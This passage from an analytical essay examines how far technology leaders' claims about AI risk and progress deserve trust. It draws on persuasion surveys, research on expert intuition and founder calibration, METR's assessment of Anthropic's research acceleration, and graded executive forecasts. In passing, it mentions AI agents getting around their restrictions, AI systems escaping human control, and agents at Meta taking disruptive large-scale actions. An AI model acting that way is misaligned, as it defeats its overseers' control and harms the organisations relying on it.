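Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid AI progress, and participants did not believe many of its promises about health, longevity and the economy. Lab heads make similar promises in their essays, but the participants were judging the claims, not the people who make them. In the first round, participants supported six specific policies, such as government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, so advocates of regulation may not need the public to believe any executive's forecast.

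### Surveys before and after a warning

In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, measured the effect of several warnings. Georgiadis (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, watched a video or read an article, and then estimated it again. The items included a video of Musk called "I Tried To Warn You", a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's fears, and an article from the news site Vox. Across all 500 people, the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

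The Observatory had no control group that watched or read something unrelated. People who answer the same question twice within minutes, with a warning in between, can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for, and some of the rise may come from that. Videos had a larger effect than articles, but both videos featured a world-famous man, so the effect of fame can't be separated from the effect of format. Comparing the Musk video with the Hawking one would compare an executive with a scientist, but the two men said different things, and 50 people per video is too few to detect any but a very large difference.

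A more recent survey found a similar rise without an executive involved. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who attended a Harvard event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two AI safety researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. This survey also had no control group, and people who choose to attend such an event aren't typical of the public. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered them. If this pattern holds elsewhere, executives' warnings will most affect the people who know least about AI, who make up most of their audience.

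### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives people the same message about AI risk and varies only whether it comes from an executive or a scientist. The psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss used this method in 1951, when they gave students identical articles attributed to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. An article about atomic submarines, for instance, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trustworthy sources changed more opinions at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared.

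Two recent studies come fairly close to testing this. In one, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read a randomly chosen text by computer scientist Stuart Russell, Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy, or former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Others read a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. Each writer made a different argument, so any difference in the experts' reactions could come from the argument or from the writer.

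*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an April 2026 experiment with 635 Chinese adults. Each read a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to one of six kinds of source, including scientists and AI companies. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. The design suits the question, but people may respond differently to a named executive than to a company. The results also might not apply to the United States, given that 83% of Edelman's Chinese respondents trusted chief executives to tell the truth about generative AI, compared with 27% of its American respondents.

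A better experiment would show participants a short statement about AI risk, attributed at random to an AI company's chief executive, a senior scientist at the same company, a university scientist or nobody. Comparing the executive with the company's scientist would show the effect of the job, and comparing the two scientists would show the effect of the employer. Half of the participants would read a warning and half a reassurance. Everyone would then estimate the probability of a catastrophe and rate the speaker's honesty and knowledge separately. A second round of questions a month later would show whether people remembered the claim after forgetting who made it.

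If estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 400 people in each of the eight groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. With 50 people per group, the same chance would require a difference of about 14 points. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with real statements by Musk or Huang to test whether a famous name has an effect beyond the job title.

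### How a distrusted speaker can still matter

A speaker can bring up a subject without being believed about it. When the Observatory asked people in 2023 to list three events that might cause human extinction within a century, more than 90% mentioned neither AI nor robots, according to one of its researchers. Someone who hears Musk's warning and distrusts him may still consider the possibility and look for better evidence. In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi at the University of Zurich, which Huber described, people remained alert to AI's present harms even after reading apocalyptic warnings, although critics have worried that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. A legislature may find it harder than an individual to attend to both present harms and extinction, because its time is limited.

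Distrust can even make a warning more alarming. One article in the Observatory's surveys came from the news site Salon, which called human-level AI a giant risk in its headline and asked why society was entrusting its development to technology executives. A reader who accepts that argument becomes more worried about AI because they distrust the people building it. Distrust doesn't help reassurance in the same way, since reassurance depends on the listener trusting the speaker.

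Executives also don't need to convince most of the public if they can convince people with money or power. Laughlin found that trust in AI companies to use AI responsibly exceeded distrust by 11 points among Americans earning over $100,000 a year, while distrust exceeded trust by 22 points among those earning under $50,000. Most investors and senior officials are in the first group. An investor may also act on a remark by Huang without believing it, because other investors are likely to act on it.

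Finally, leaders can signal to partisans which side to take. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,519 US adults in October 2025, found that Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to consider AI very or extremely risky for society (about 49% and 47%). Trust in AI companies has since diverged between the parties. By Laughlin's figures, Democrats' average net trust in ten AI brands fell from above 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18.

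Voters without a settled view of AI risk may adopt the view of a leader they associate with their own party, or reject a warning because it comes from the other side. Only 12% of AP-NORC's respondents said they were extremely or very likely to consider information factual because it came from someone they agreed with politically, although another 50% said they were moderately likely to. The true influence of political agreement could be larger, since people often misjudge what affects their opinions, as the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment did.

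## What founding, managing and investing teach about AI risk

Technology leaders have spent years making decisions without knowing how they would turn out, and some of that experience probably helps them judge AI risk. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had expected to disagree about the value of experience, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on a test for it. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuition failed, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition often worked remarkably well. They concluded that both kinds of result were right, and that whether intuition worked depended mainly on the kind of work people did.

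### When experience makes intuition reliable

They describe skilled intuition as a form of recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern the expert has met before, and the expert recalls the answer. They give the example of nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first the nurses couldn't explain how.

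People can acquire this ability only in surroundings regular enough to offer valid cues, which are signs that reliably indicate what will happen next. They also need plenty of practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn these cues. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise develops only under specifiable conditions like these.

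Long experience tends to produce confidence without skill where there are no valid cues. Kahneman and Klein include predictions of individual share prices and long-term political forecasts in this category. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease.

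**Hiring** meets these conditions rather poorly. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that lists personnel selectors, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among the professions in which experienced people perform badly. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value. A founder who has hired hundreds of engineers has more evidence, but seldom learns how the rejected candidates would have done. Founders who give their favourite recruits the best projects may also be making their predictions come true, much as the physician did.

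Technology leaders probably learn most from product decisions. A company with a popular website can show two versions of a page to different users and know within days which one sells more. Someone who has watched thousands of these tests may well develop a feel for what customers want. But feedback on a new chip or kind of device takes years, and a founder may make only a handful of decisions about such products in a career.

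**Venture investment** is harder still, because an investor may wait most of a decade to learn whether a start-up has succeeded, and by then the market has changed. Kahneman and Klein also point out that financial analysts may judge a firm's commercial prospects well without being able to tell whether its shares are underpriced. They call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the norm among professionals. Professionals and the people watching them find it hard to tell where the skill ends.

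Judgments about an unprecedented catastrophe meet neither condition. Nobody has seen enough cases to learn the cues, and the feedback would come once, too late to use. In a safety report on its earlier model Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind described its scenarios for harm from automated AI research as "abstract, uncertain, and novel". Jensen Huang, Dario Amodei and professors of machine learning therefore all lack a trained intuition about the odds of an AI catastrophe.

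Smaller failures do recur, though, so an engineer who has often watched AI agents get around their restrictions may have learned what tends to happen first. Klein also stresses that real experts are good at noticing when a situation is unfamiliar, so a researcher's unease about a model deserves attention even before anyone can explain it. But a researcher can notice that something is strange without knowing how likely it is to end in disaster.

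Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but a leader may have reached an estimate by careful reasoning. The leader can then publish the reasoning, and listeners can judge it without relying much on the leader's career.

### What founders repeat from one company to the next

People who start more than one company provide some of the best evidence that founders have real skill. In *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010) studied 8,753 founders who joined 3,796 venture-backed companies between 1986 and 2000. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. Other things being equal, founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of succeeding with their next company, compared with 21% for first-time founders and 22% for those who had failed before.

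The difference between 30% for proven founders and 21% for beginners is meaningful, but about seven in ten proven founders still didn't succeed the next time. The 22% for founders who had failed before counts slightly against the belief that founders learn a great deal from failure. Those who persuaded investors to back them again were presumably among the more promising, yet they did hardly better than beginners. They may have had more trouble attracting good staff, though, which would hide some of what they had learned.

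Much of the skill seems to be timing. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Gompers and colleagues found that the success rate for the industry and year of a founder's first company best predicted how the next one would do. Founders who had chosen a good industry and year were more likely to choose well again, but founders who had only beaten their direct competitors were not.

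This is the strongest evidence for listening to founders about the pace of AI. Sensing that a technology is about to take off is much closer to forecasting AI progress than managing a sales force is. However, part of the repeated success comes from reputation, which makes it easier to win staff and customers, so a small advantage in skill becomes a larger advantage in results.

Most founders in the study also stayed in their original field. Among those whose first company was in biotechnology or healthcare, 77% of later companies were in the same field, and the figure for internet and computer founders was 66%. The 30% success rate is therefore mostly evidence that skill carries over from one company to a similar one. It offers little evidence about whether skill learned by selling software helps someone estimate the probability of human extinction.

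### Why investors' success persists

Venture investors' results also persist. Steven Kaplan and Antoinette Schoar reported in *Private Equity Performance* (2005) that firms whose fund had outperformed the industry were likely to outperform it again with their next fund, and that firms that had done badly were likely to do badly again. Mutual funds' results persist much less. The natural explanation is that some investors are better than others at choosing companies.

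Ramana Nanda, Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson examined that explanation in *The persistent effect of initial success* (2020), using data on individual investments. For each additional company that went public among a firm's first ten investments, the firm's later investments went public at a rate up to 8% higher, for example up to 21.6% instead of 20%. The advantage faded over time.

The firms' early success came largely from investing in the right places at the right times, and they showed no lasting ability to do that again. But that success got them into later funding rounds and larger groups of investors. Nanda and his co-authors concluded that early success, even if it owed much to luck, gave a firm access to better deals. So an investor who backed several famous AI companies may have predicted the future well, or may already have been so well known that the founders came to him.

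There is also some evidence that investors are skilled at choosing people. *Skill vs. Luck in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the 2010 study, found that experienced investors were better at identifying first-time founders who would go on to start more companies. The 2010 version adds that backing from a leading firm improved results for first-time founders and for those who had failed, but not for those who had already succeeded. Leading firms may recognise talent that others miss, or they may help inexperienced founders more. Either skill would be valuable, but it would have little to do with judging whether an AI system could escape human control.

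### Founders' confidence and executives' calibration

Founders tend to be very confident about their own companies. Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 people who had recently become business owners for *Entrepreneurs' perceived chances for success* (1988). Of these, 81% put their own chance of success at seven in ten or better, and 33% put it at ten in ten. Only 39% gave other businesses like theirs a chance of seven in ten or better. Poorly prepared owners were just as optimistic as well-prepared ones.

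Most of those surveyed ran small businesses, so the figures may not fit the founders of AI labs exactly. But all founders have to persuade themselves and others to take a chance, and people who estimate the odds soberly often stay in their jobs instead of starting companies. Such optimism can also coexist with alarm about AI. A founder who thinks most companies like his will fail but his own will succeed could also think AI is very dangerous in other people's hands and fairly safe in his. Several lab heads have warned about AI while building it, partly on the grounds that someone more careful should lead its development. They may be right, but the survey gives a reason to ask for evidence beyond their confidence.

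Poor calibration, a mismatch between how sure people are and how often they are right, is different from optimism. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey measured the calibration of senior financial executives, most of them chief financial officers. Over ten years, they collected more than 13,300 of the executives' forecasts of the American stock market's return. Each executive gave a range meant to have an 80% chance of containing the coming year's return, but the return fell inside it only 36% of the time.

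The ranges would have had to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain 80% of the results, if returns follow a bell curve and the ranges were centred in the right place. Nobody can predict the stock market a year ahead with much accuracy, but someone who knows this can still be well calibrated by giving a wide range. Most of these executives didn't, although they worked with financial figures every day.

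Chief financial officers who gave overly narrow ranges for the market also tended to do so for their own companies' prospects. Overconfidence may carry over between subjects more easily than skill does. The study didn't cover founders or ask about AI, but it makes very precise or very extreme probabilities from executives harder to take at face value. That includes Huang's 0%, and it would equally include a lab head's estimate of exactly 25% for the risk of extinction, if given without explaining how they arrived at it.

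### Twenty bets with a 5% chance each

Venture investing also trains people to think about risk in a way that suits funds but can go badly wrong elsewhere. If a fund makes 20 independent investments, each with a 5% chance of huge success, the chance that all of them miss is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one hit is about 64%.

If the $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of its 20 companies and a hit returns fifty times the stake, one hit brings in $250 million. The fund can't lose more than $5 million on any one company. An investor with these odds can be quite relaxed about failure, since the fund does well even though 19 of the 20 companies fail on average.

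If the 5% event is instead an irreversible disaster for everyone, and the 20 bets are successive releases of increasingly powerful AI models, the same arithmetic gives a 64% chance of ruin. Profits from the other releases can't make up for it, and the remaining bets can't be placed. Making 40 bets would raise the fund's chance of a success to 87%, but 40 releases would raise the chance of disaster to the same level. To keep the total risk over 20 releases down to 1%, the risk from each release could be only about one in 2,000.

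The 5% is invented, and the result depends heavily on each release's risk being independent of the others. If one hidden flaw determines whether all the releases cause a disaster or none does, the total risk is 5% however many there are. Real releases probably fall in between, because companies reuse safety methods from one model to the next but also give each model new abilities. Companies might also learn enough from earlier releases to make later ones safer. Even so, a risk that seems small for a single release can become large if developers keep taking it.

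Venture investors learn to ask what will happen if an idea works. A fund loses far more by turning down the next Google than by backing another failure, and most of the great successes also faced sensible objections, so a good investor learns not to be put off by objections that sound sensible. When the risk is ruinous, ignoring a correct objection is the worse mistake. Heeding a false one would still do harm, because it would delay whatever medicines and other benefits AI might bring, but people can recover from a delay and not from extinction.

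Investing can also teach people to take small probabilities seriously. Someone who would stake $5 million on a 5% chance of success has little reason to dismiss a 5% chance of disaster as too small to matter. This habit doesn't determine what investors conclude about AI. Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen, both venture capitalists, have quarrelled about it in public, and Ian Hogarth warned about the technology while investing in it.

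### Whether business also teaches people to survive

Good investors would object that this makes them sound like gamblers, when they think most about staying in business. They limit how much they put into any one company, pay in stages so that they can stop if things go badly, and keep money in reserve. A well-known formula for sizing repeated bets, which the physicist John Kelly published in 1956, can give a small stake even when the average return is high. If a bet has a 5% chance of returning fifty times the stake, the average return is two and a half times the stake. The formula gives a stake of only about 3% of one's wealth, because a run of losses on larger bets would do too much damage.

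Managers have similar habits, such as buying insurance, keeping spare suppliers and rehearsing for emergencies. Klein devised the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member spends two minutes writing down why. Kahneman, who was usually more sceptical of expert judgment than Klein, agreed that it was promising. An AI company could run a premortem before a release, and a leader who had run many might be better than most academics at noticing how an organisation could fail under pressure.

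This is a good reply, and some of these methods transfer. Giving a new model to a few users first, for example, resembles paying a start-up in stages. But these methods work in business because someone can cap the loss, and a developer may be unable to cap the loss from a system that gets out of control. A fund manager who follows Kelly's formula keeps 97% of the money out of the bet, whereas everyone alive would be exposed to an AI catastrophe. Ruin in business also leaves survivors, since a bankrupt company's employees find other jobs and its competitors learn from its mistakes.

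Founders can also draw the wrong lesson from near-ruin. In 2008 Elon Musk put most of his remaining fortune into Tesla and SpaceX while both were close to failing, and both recovered. Founders who took similar risks and lost everything rarely end up advising governments, so the best-known founders' memories of such risks are likely to be too encouraging.

### What lab heads know that outsiders don't

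Even if business experience teaches little about catastrophe, lab heads have access to evidence that outsiders don't. They can find out what unreleased models do and how much computing power the company plans to buy. They hear about security failures the company hasn't yet disclosed, and they feel the pressure to respond when a competitor releases something better. They also have a fair idea of how many engineers it would take to comply with a testing rule.

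OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how detailed this knowledge can be. The company measured five things, nearly all of which an outsider would have to guess at: how much its staff used AI agents, what that use cost relative to human labour, how researchers divided their time, how many experiments they ran and how quickly its models improved on a general index of ability.

An investigation at Anthropic offers a way to check an insider's public claim. In September, Amodei wrote that progress had sped up drastically, mainly because AI was helping to build new AI. METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, was then in the middle of an eleven-week study of the company. It examined unpublished data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026),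 METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the test results, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR's study mostly supports Amodei, who had told the public about the acceleration nearly two months before METR published, so his inside knowledge was valuable on this question.

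But a company can sound more certain in public than it is in private. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this statement with a private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

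The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because it bears on whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. A reader of the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

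Outsiders still can't check most of METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's word, which is still better than having only the company's, because METR has seen the data. METR also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain how to put it together, so even someone who had seen everything would not know exactly how fast AI was improving.

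Other kinds of inside information vary in reliability. A company's spending plans are fairly reliable, since contracts for chips and data centres are hard to invent and investors eventually see the bills. Lab heads know how much pressure they feel from competitors, but they can only guess what those competitors would do if everyone agreed to slow down. They also know better than any legislator what a rule would cost them, but they have an obvious reason to exaggerate the cost of a rule they dislike. Legislators also need to know the rule's benefits, which mostly go to other people.

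### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google DeepMind appeared to give two different answers within two months about how much AI was helping it build AI. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kavukcuoglu had led the lab only since August (羅, *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, 2026).

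Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model 53 points on an independent index of ability, compared with 30 for Google's previous model above its cheaper "Flash" class, released more than seven months earlier. The best Flash model in the comparison had already reached 41, so the more recent improvement was only about half of that gap.

Much of the apparent conflict between the two statements comes from the meaning of "recursive self-improvement." In The News International's account, it means AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next generation, though the term can also suggest a machine that redesigns itself without help. The October report had already found nearly the same thing, that AI was automating some parts of research while humans remained involved. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu did not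 claim that the process runs on its own.

AI can also be a major factor in progress without speeding it up, because AI's contribution is measured against what would have happened without it, not against the previous year. Suppose a lab's models gained ten points on some index last year and ten more this year. If the easy improvements had run out, and the lab would have gained only six points this year without AI, then AI contributed four of the ten. Most people would call that a major factor, but progress was no faster than last year.

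The two statements also cover different models. The October report was about Argon, while Kavukcuoglu was discussing four Gemini 4 models that Google released between 13 October and 18 November. AI may have helped more with the later models, but this explains only a little, since Google's researchers must have done much of the work on them before or around the time the report came out.

The statements therefore don't strictly contradict each other, but AI's help seems minor in the October finding on acceleration and central in the interview.

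The October report deserves more weight on whether progress has sped up, because it answers that question directly in a formal assessment of the risks from automated research. The interview is reasonable evidence that the head of the lab considers AI's help important, but no published estimate of how important accompanied it. Outside evaluators could settle much of this if Google DeepMind gave them the kind of access METR had at Anthropic and let them estimate how fast its models would have improved without AI. Until then, the case is a reason not to treat one sentence from a lab head as a measurement, even when he has seen all the data.

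### Which experience helps with which claim

The table sets four kinds of experience against the five kinds of claim that technology leaders make about AI. Many leaders have more than one kind of experience, and some also have research training, which can help them assess claims about present systems and the pace of progress.

| Claim | Founding a company | Managing a large company | Investing | Running an AI lab |
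|---|---|---|---|---|
| What present systems do | Little, unless the company builds AI | Some, from using AI at work | Some, from companies in the portfolio | A great deal about the lab's own models |
| How fast AI will improve | Some, especially after repeated good timing | Some, if the company supplies chips or data centres | A little, from seeing many start-ups early | A good deal about the near future, less about later years |
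| How likely a catastrophe is | Almost nothing | A little, about how organisations fail | Respect for small probabilities, but a habit of accepting failures | Early sight of warning signs, but no trained sense of the odds |
| What a law would do | A little, about burdens on new companies | The cost of compliance | Some, about effects on funding | The cost and practicality of testing rules |
| What society should value | No special standing | No special standing | No special standing | No special standing |

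## How their forecasts of AI progress have fared

Lab heads see evidence about the near future of AI that outsiders lack, so their forecasts ought to be better than other people's. The dates for enough of those forecasts have passed to allow a rough check. The writer Benjamin Todd scored several groups of forecasters in October 2026 and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Websites that list famous predictions have marked most of the same leaders' forecasts as failures. Both verdicts are defensible, because Todd measured how late the predicted developments arrived, while the websites record whether they arrived on time.

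### What makes a forecast gradable

Other people can grade a forecast only if it has a date, a measurable outcome and a stated probability. Nobody can show that a forecast without a date is wrong, and if the outcome can't be measured, the forecaster and the critics can keep arguing about whether it came true.

Executives leave out the probability more often than any other part of a forecast. If a forecaster gives an event a 65% chance and it doesn't happen, that is only weak evidence of poor judgment, because about one in three such forecasts should fail even when the forecaster is well calibrated. If the forecaster had said 95%, the failure would be much stronger evidence, because only one in twenty should fail.

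Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, a website that grades predictions, accepts only verifiable claims that come from a named person and have an explicit or strongly implied deadline. It doesn't require a probability, and few executives' predictions include one. Jensen Huang's 2024 forecast that AI would pass every human test within five years has a date and a fairly clear outcome, but no probability. Other predictions have a date and a word like "probably", but no agreed way to measure the result.

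### Todd's scoring of 18 months of progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts by superforecasters, the general public, AI experts, company leaders and himself with what had happened since early 2025. The table lists his main questions. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test. The "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time.

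| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026; most others lower | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026; most others lower | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
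| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly the only people who overestimated it, and only slightly.

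The researchers' miss on mathematics is the largest in the table. More than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences answered that survey in December 2024. Less than two years later, according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, although formal validation could take several years. Todd also did badly, having given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

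Todd gives two reasons why forecasts, including his own, underestimated the pace of progress. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the next step to be two points will guess far too low.

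His first reason also limits what the results can show. If one uncertain fact (whether the faster trend would continue) explains most of the errors, the seven questions are closer to a single test than to seven independent ones. Had progress slowed in 2025, the superforecasters might have done best and the company leaders worst, even if nobody had reasoned differently. The ranking of groups has changed before. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared an earlier survey of 352 AI researchers with the following six years and judged their forecasts of 32 milestones "just right" overall.

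The choice of questions probably favours the optimists as well. Four of the seven are about mathematics and programming or rely heavily on them, and companies can train models more easily in these subjects because computers can check the answers automatically. On the wider economy, the people who expected little change were right. The groups' forecasts are also hard to compare. Superforecasters and experts answered survey questions with numbers, while company leaders mostly made their predictions in interviews and essays, so somebody has to choose which remarks to count and decide what they meant.

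Todd has a stake in the answer. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing chief executives' hype, so a finding that the executives were nearly right also vindicates him. But he openly acknowledges his own wrong predictions, and most of the outcomes are public numbers that critics can check.

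### Six months means six to 18

According to Todd, anyone who had assumed that what leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

This correction is useful to someone who has to plan around a lab head's forecast, but it has two weaknesses. Todd worked it out after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on forecasts that remain open. It also becomes very loose over longer periods, if the same proportions apply. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has noted that in March 2025 Anthropic told the US government it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Tripling that two-year forecast would extend it to about the start of 2031, creating a window of more than four years and making the forecast hard to refute.

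The correction also fails when the predicted development never arrives or takes much longer than three times the promised wait. It works for some of the best-known individual predictions but not for others.

### Amodei on AI writing 90% of code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, that he thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", according to the institute's transcript. He added that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it. He gave no probability for either forecast, but said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident in his broader expectation of AI systems that would work like a country of geniuses.

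The deadline was therefore September 2025, but he hadn't said whose code. The most generous reading is that he meant Anthropic's own. Seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into the company's shared software. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Redwood Research interpreted the forecast as giving roughly a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and expected that to take nine to 15 months instead.

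Amodei had meanwhile told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, he replied that it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research considered this worse than the missed deadline. That seems fair, because outsiders can adjust for a forecaster who is always a few months early much more easily than for one who judges his own accuracy too generously, particularly when the evidence for that accuracy is inside his own company.

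Anthropic then came close to the forecast. In January 2026 a spokesperson said that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share at more than 80% of merged code as of May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction. The Decoder reported that the company's leadership put it above 90% if scripts and experimental code count. Todd's correction works reasonably well for Anthropic alone.

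Amodei's 90% forecast looks less accurate for the industry as a whole. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) puts AI's share of new code at Google at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) describes a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide between May and July 2026, and Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) reports the AI-generated share from that survey as 47%. These figures count different things, and no one has measured a share for the whole industry. But if Amodei meant programmers everywhere, as an ordinary listener would probably have assumed, AI was still well short of 90% more than a year after he had expected it to reach that level.

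Even a correct figure might mean less than it seems to. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concedes that AI may well have written 90% of the lines of code produced in March 2026. The blogger who wrote it had saved the prediction to laugh at a year later. He still calls the forecast "facile", because much of that code is for programs nobody would otherwise have written. If programmers keep writing 1,000 lines a day and AI adds another 9,000, AI's share is 90%, but it has replaced none of their work.

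Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times as much as the engineer merged in 2024. The true share is above 80%, so people at Anthropic may well be writing less code than before, but the percentage alone doesn't establish that they are. Anthropic also warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

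Amodei later made a bolder forecast. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted that AI would do almost all of software engineers' work from start to finish within six to twelve months, according to JLW Newsletter's *AGI Forecasting*. This forecast, which runs to January 2027, is a better one to judge him by because it covers whole jobs instead of lines of code. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That is a large error for a forecast about next year, though it would be small for one about 2040.

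### Altman on agents joining the workforce

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies". The forecast has a clear date, but "may" fits almost any probability, and he didn't say how much change would count as material.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that general-purpose agents sold as personal assistants, for tasks such as booking a trip, struggled to attract many users in 2025. Coding agents did much better. By September 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months.

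Altman's prediction was therefore roughly right about software companies and wrong about most others. Since the deadline, agents have spread quickly among programmers, and Cross reports that 90% of the developers JetBrains surveyed in 2026 used them every week. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts companies' spending on AI at $177 billion this year, more than four times last year's figure, although Menlo has invested in Anthropic and benefits from the impression of a boom. Replacing employees has proved harder. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a report that Meta abandoned a plan to cut some teams by 60%, and that agents had taken "large-scale, disruptive actions".

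### Musk on superhuman AI and self-driving cars

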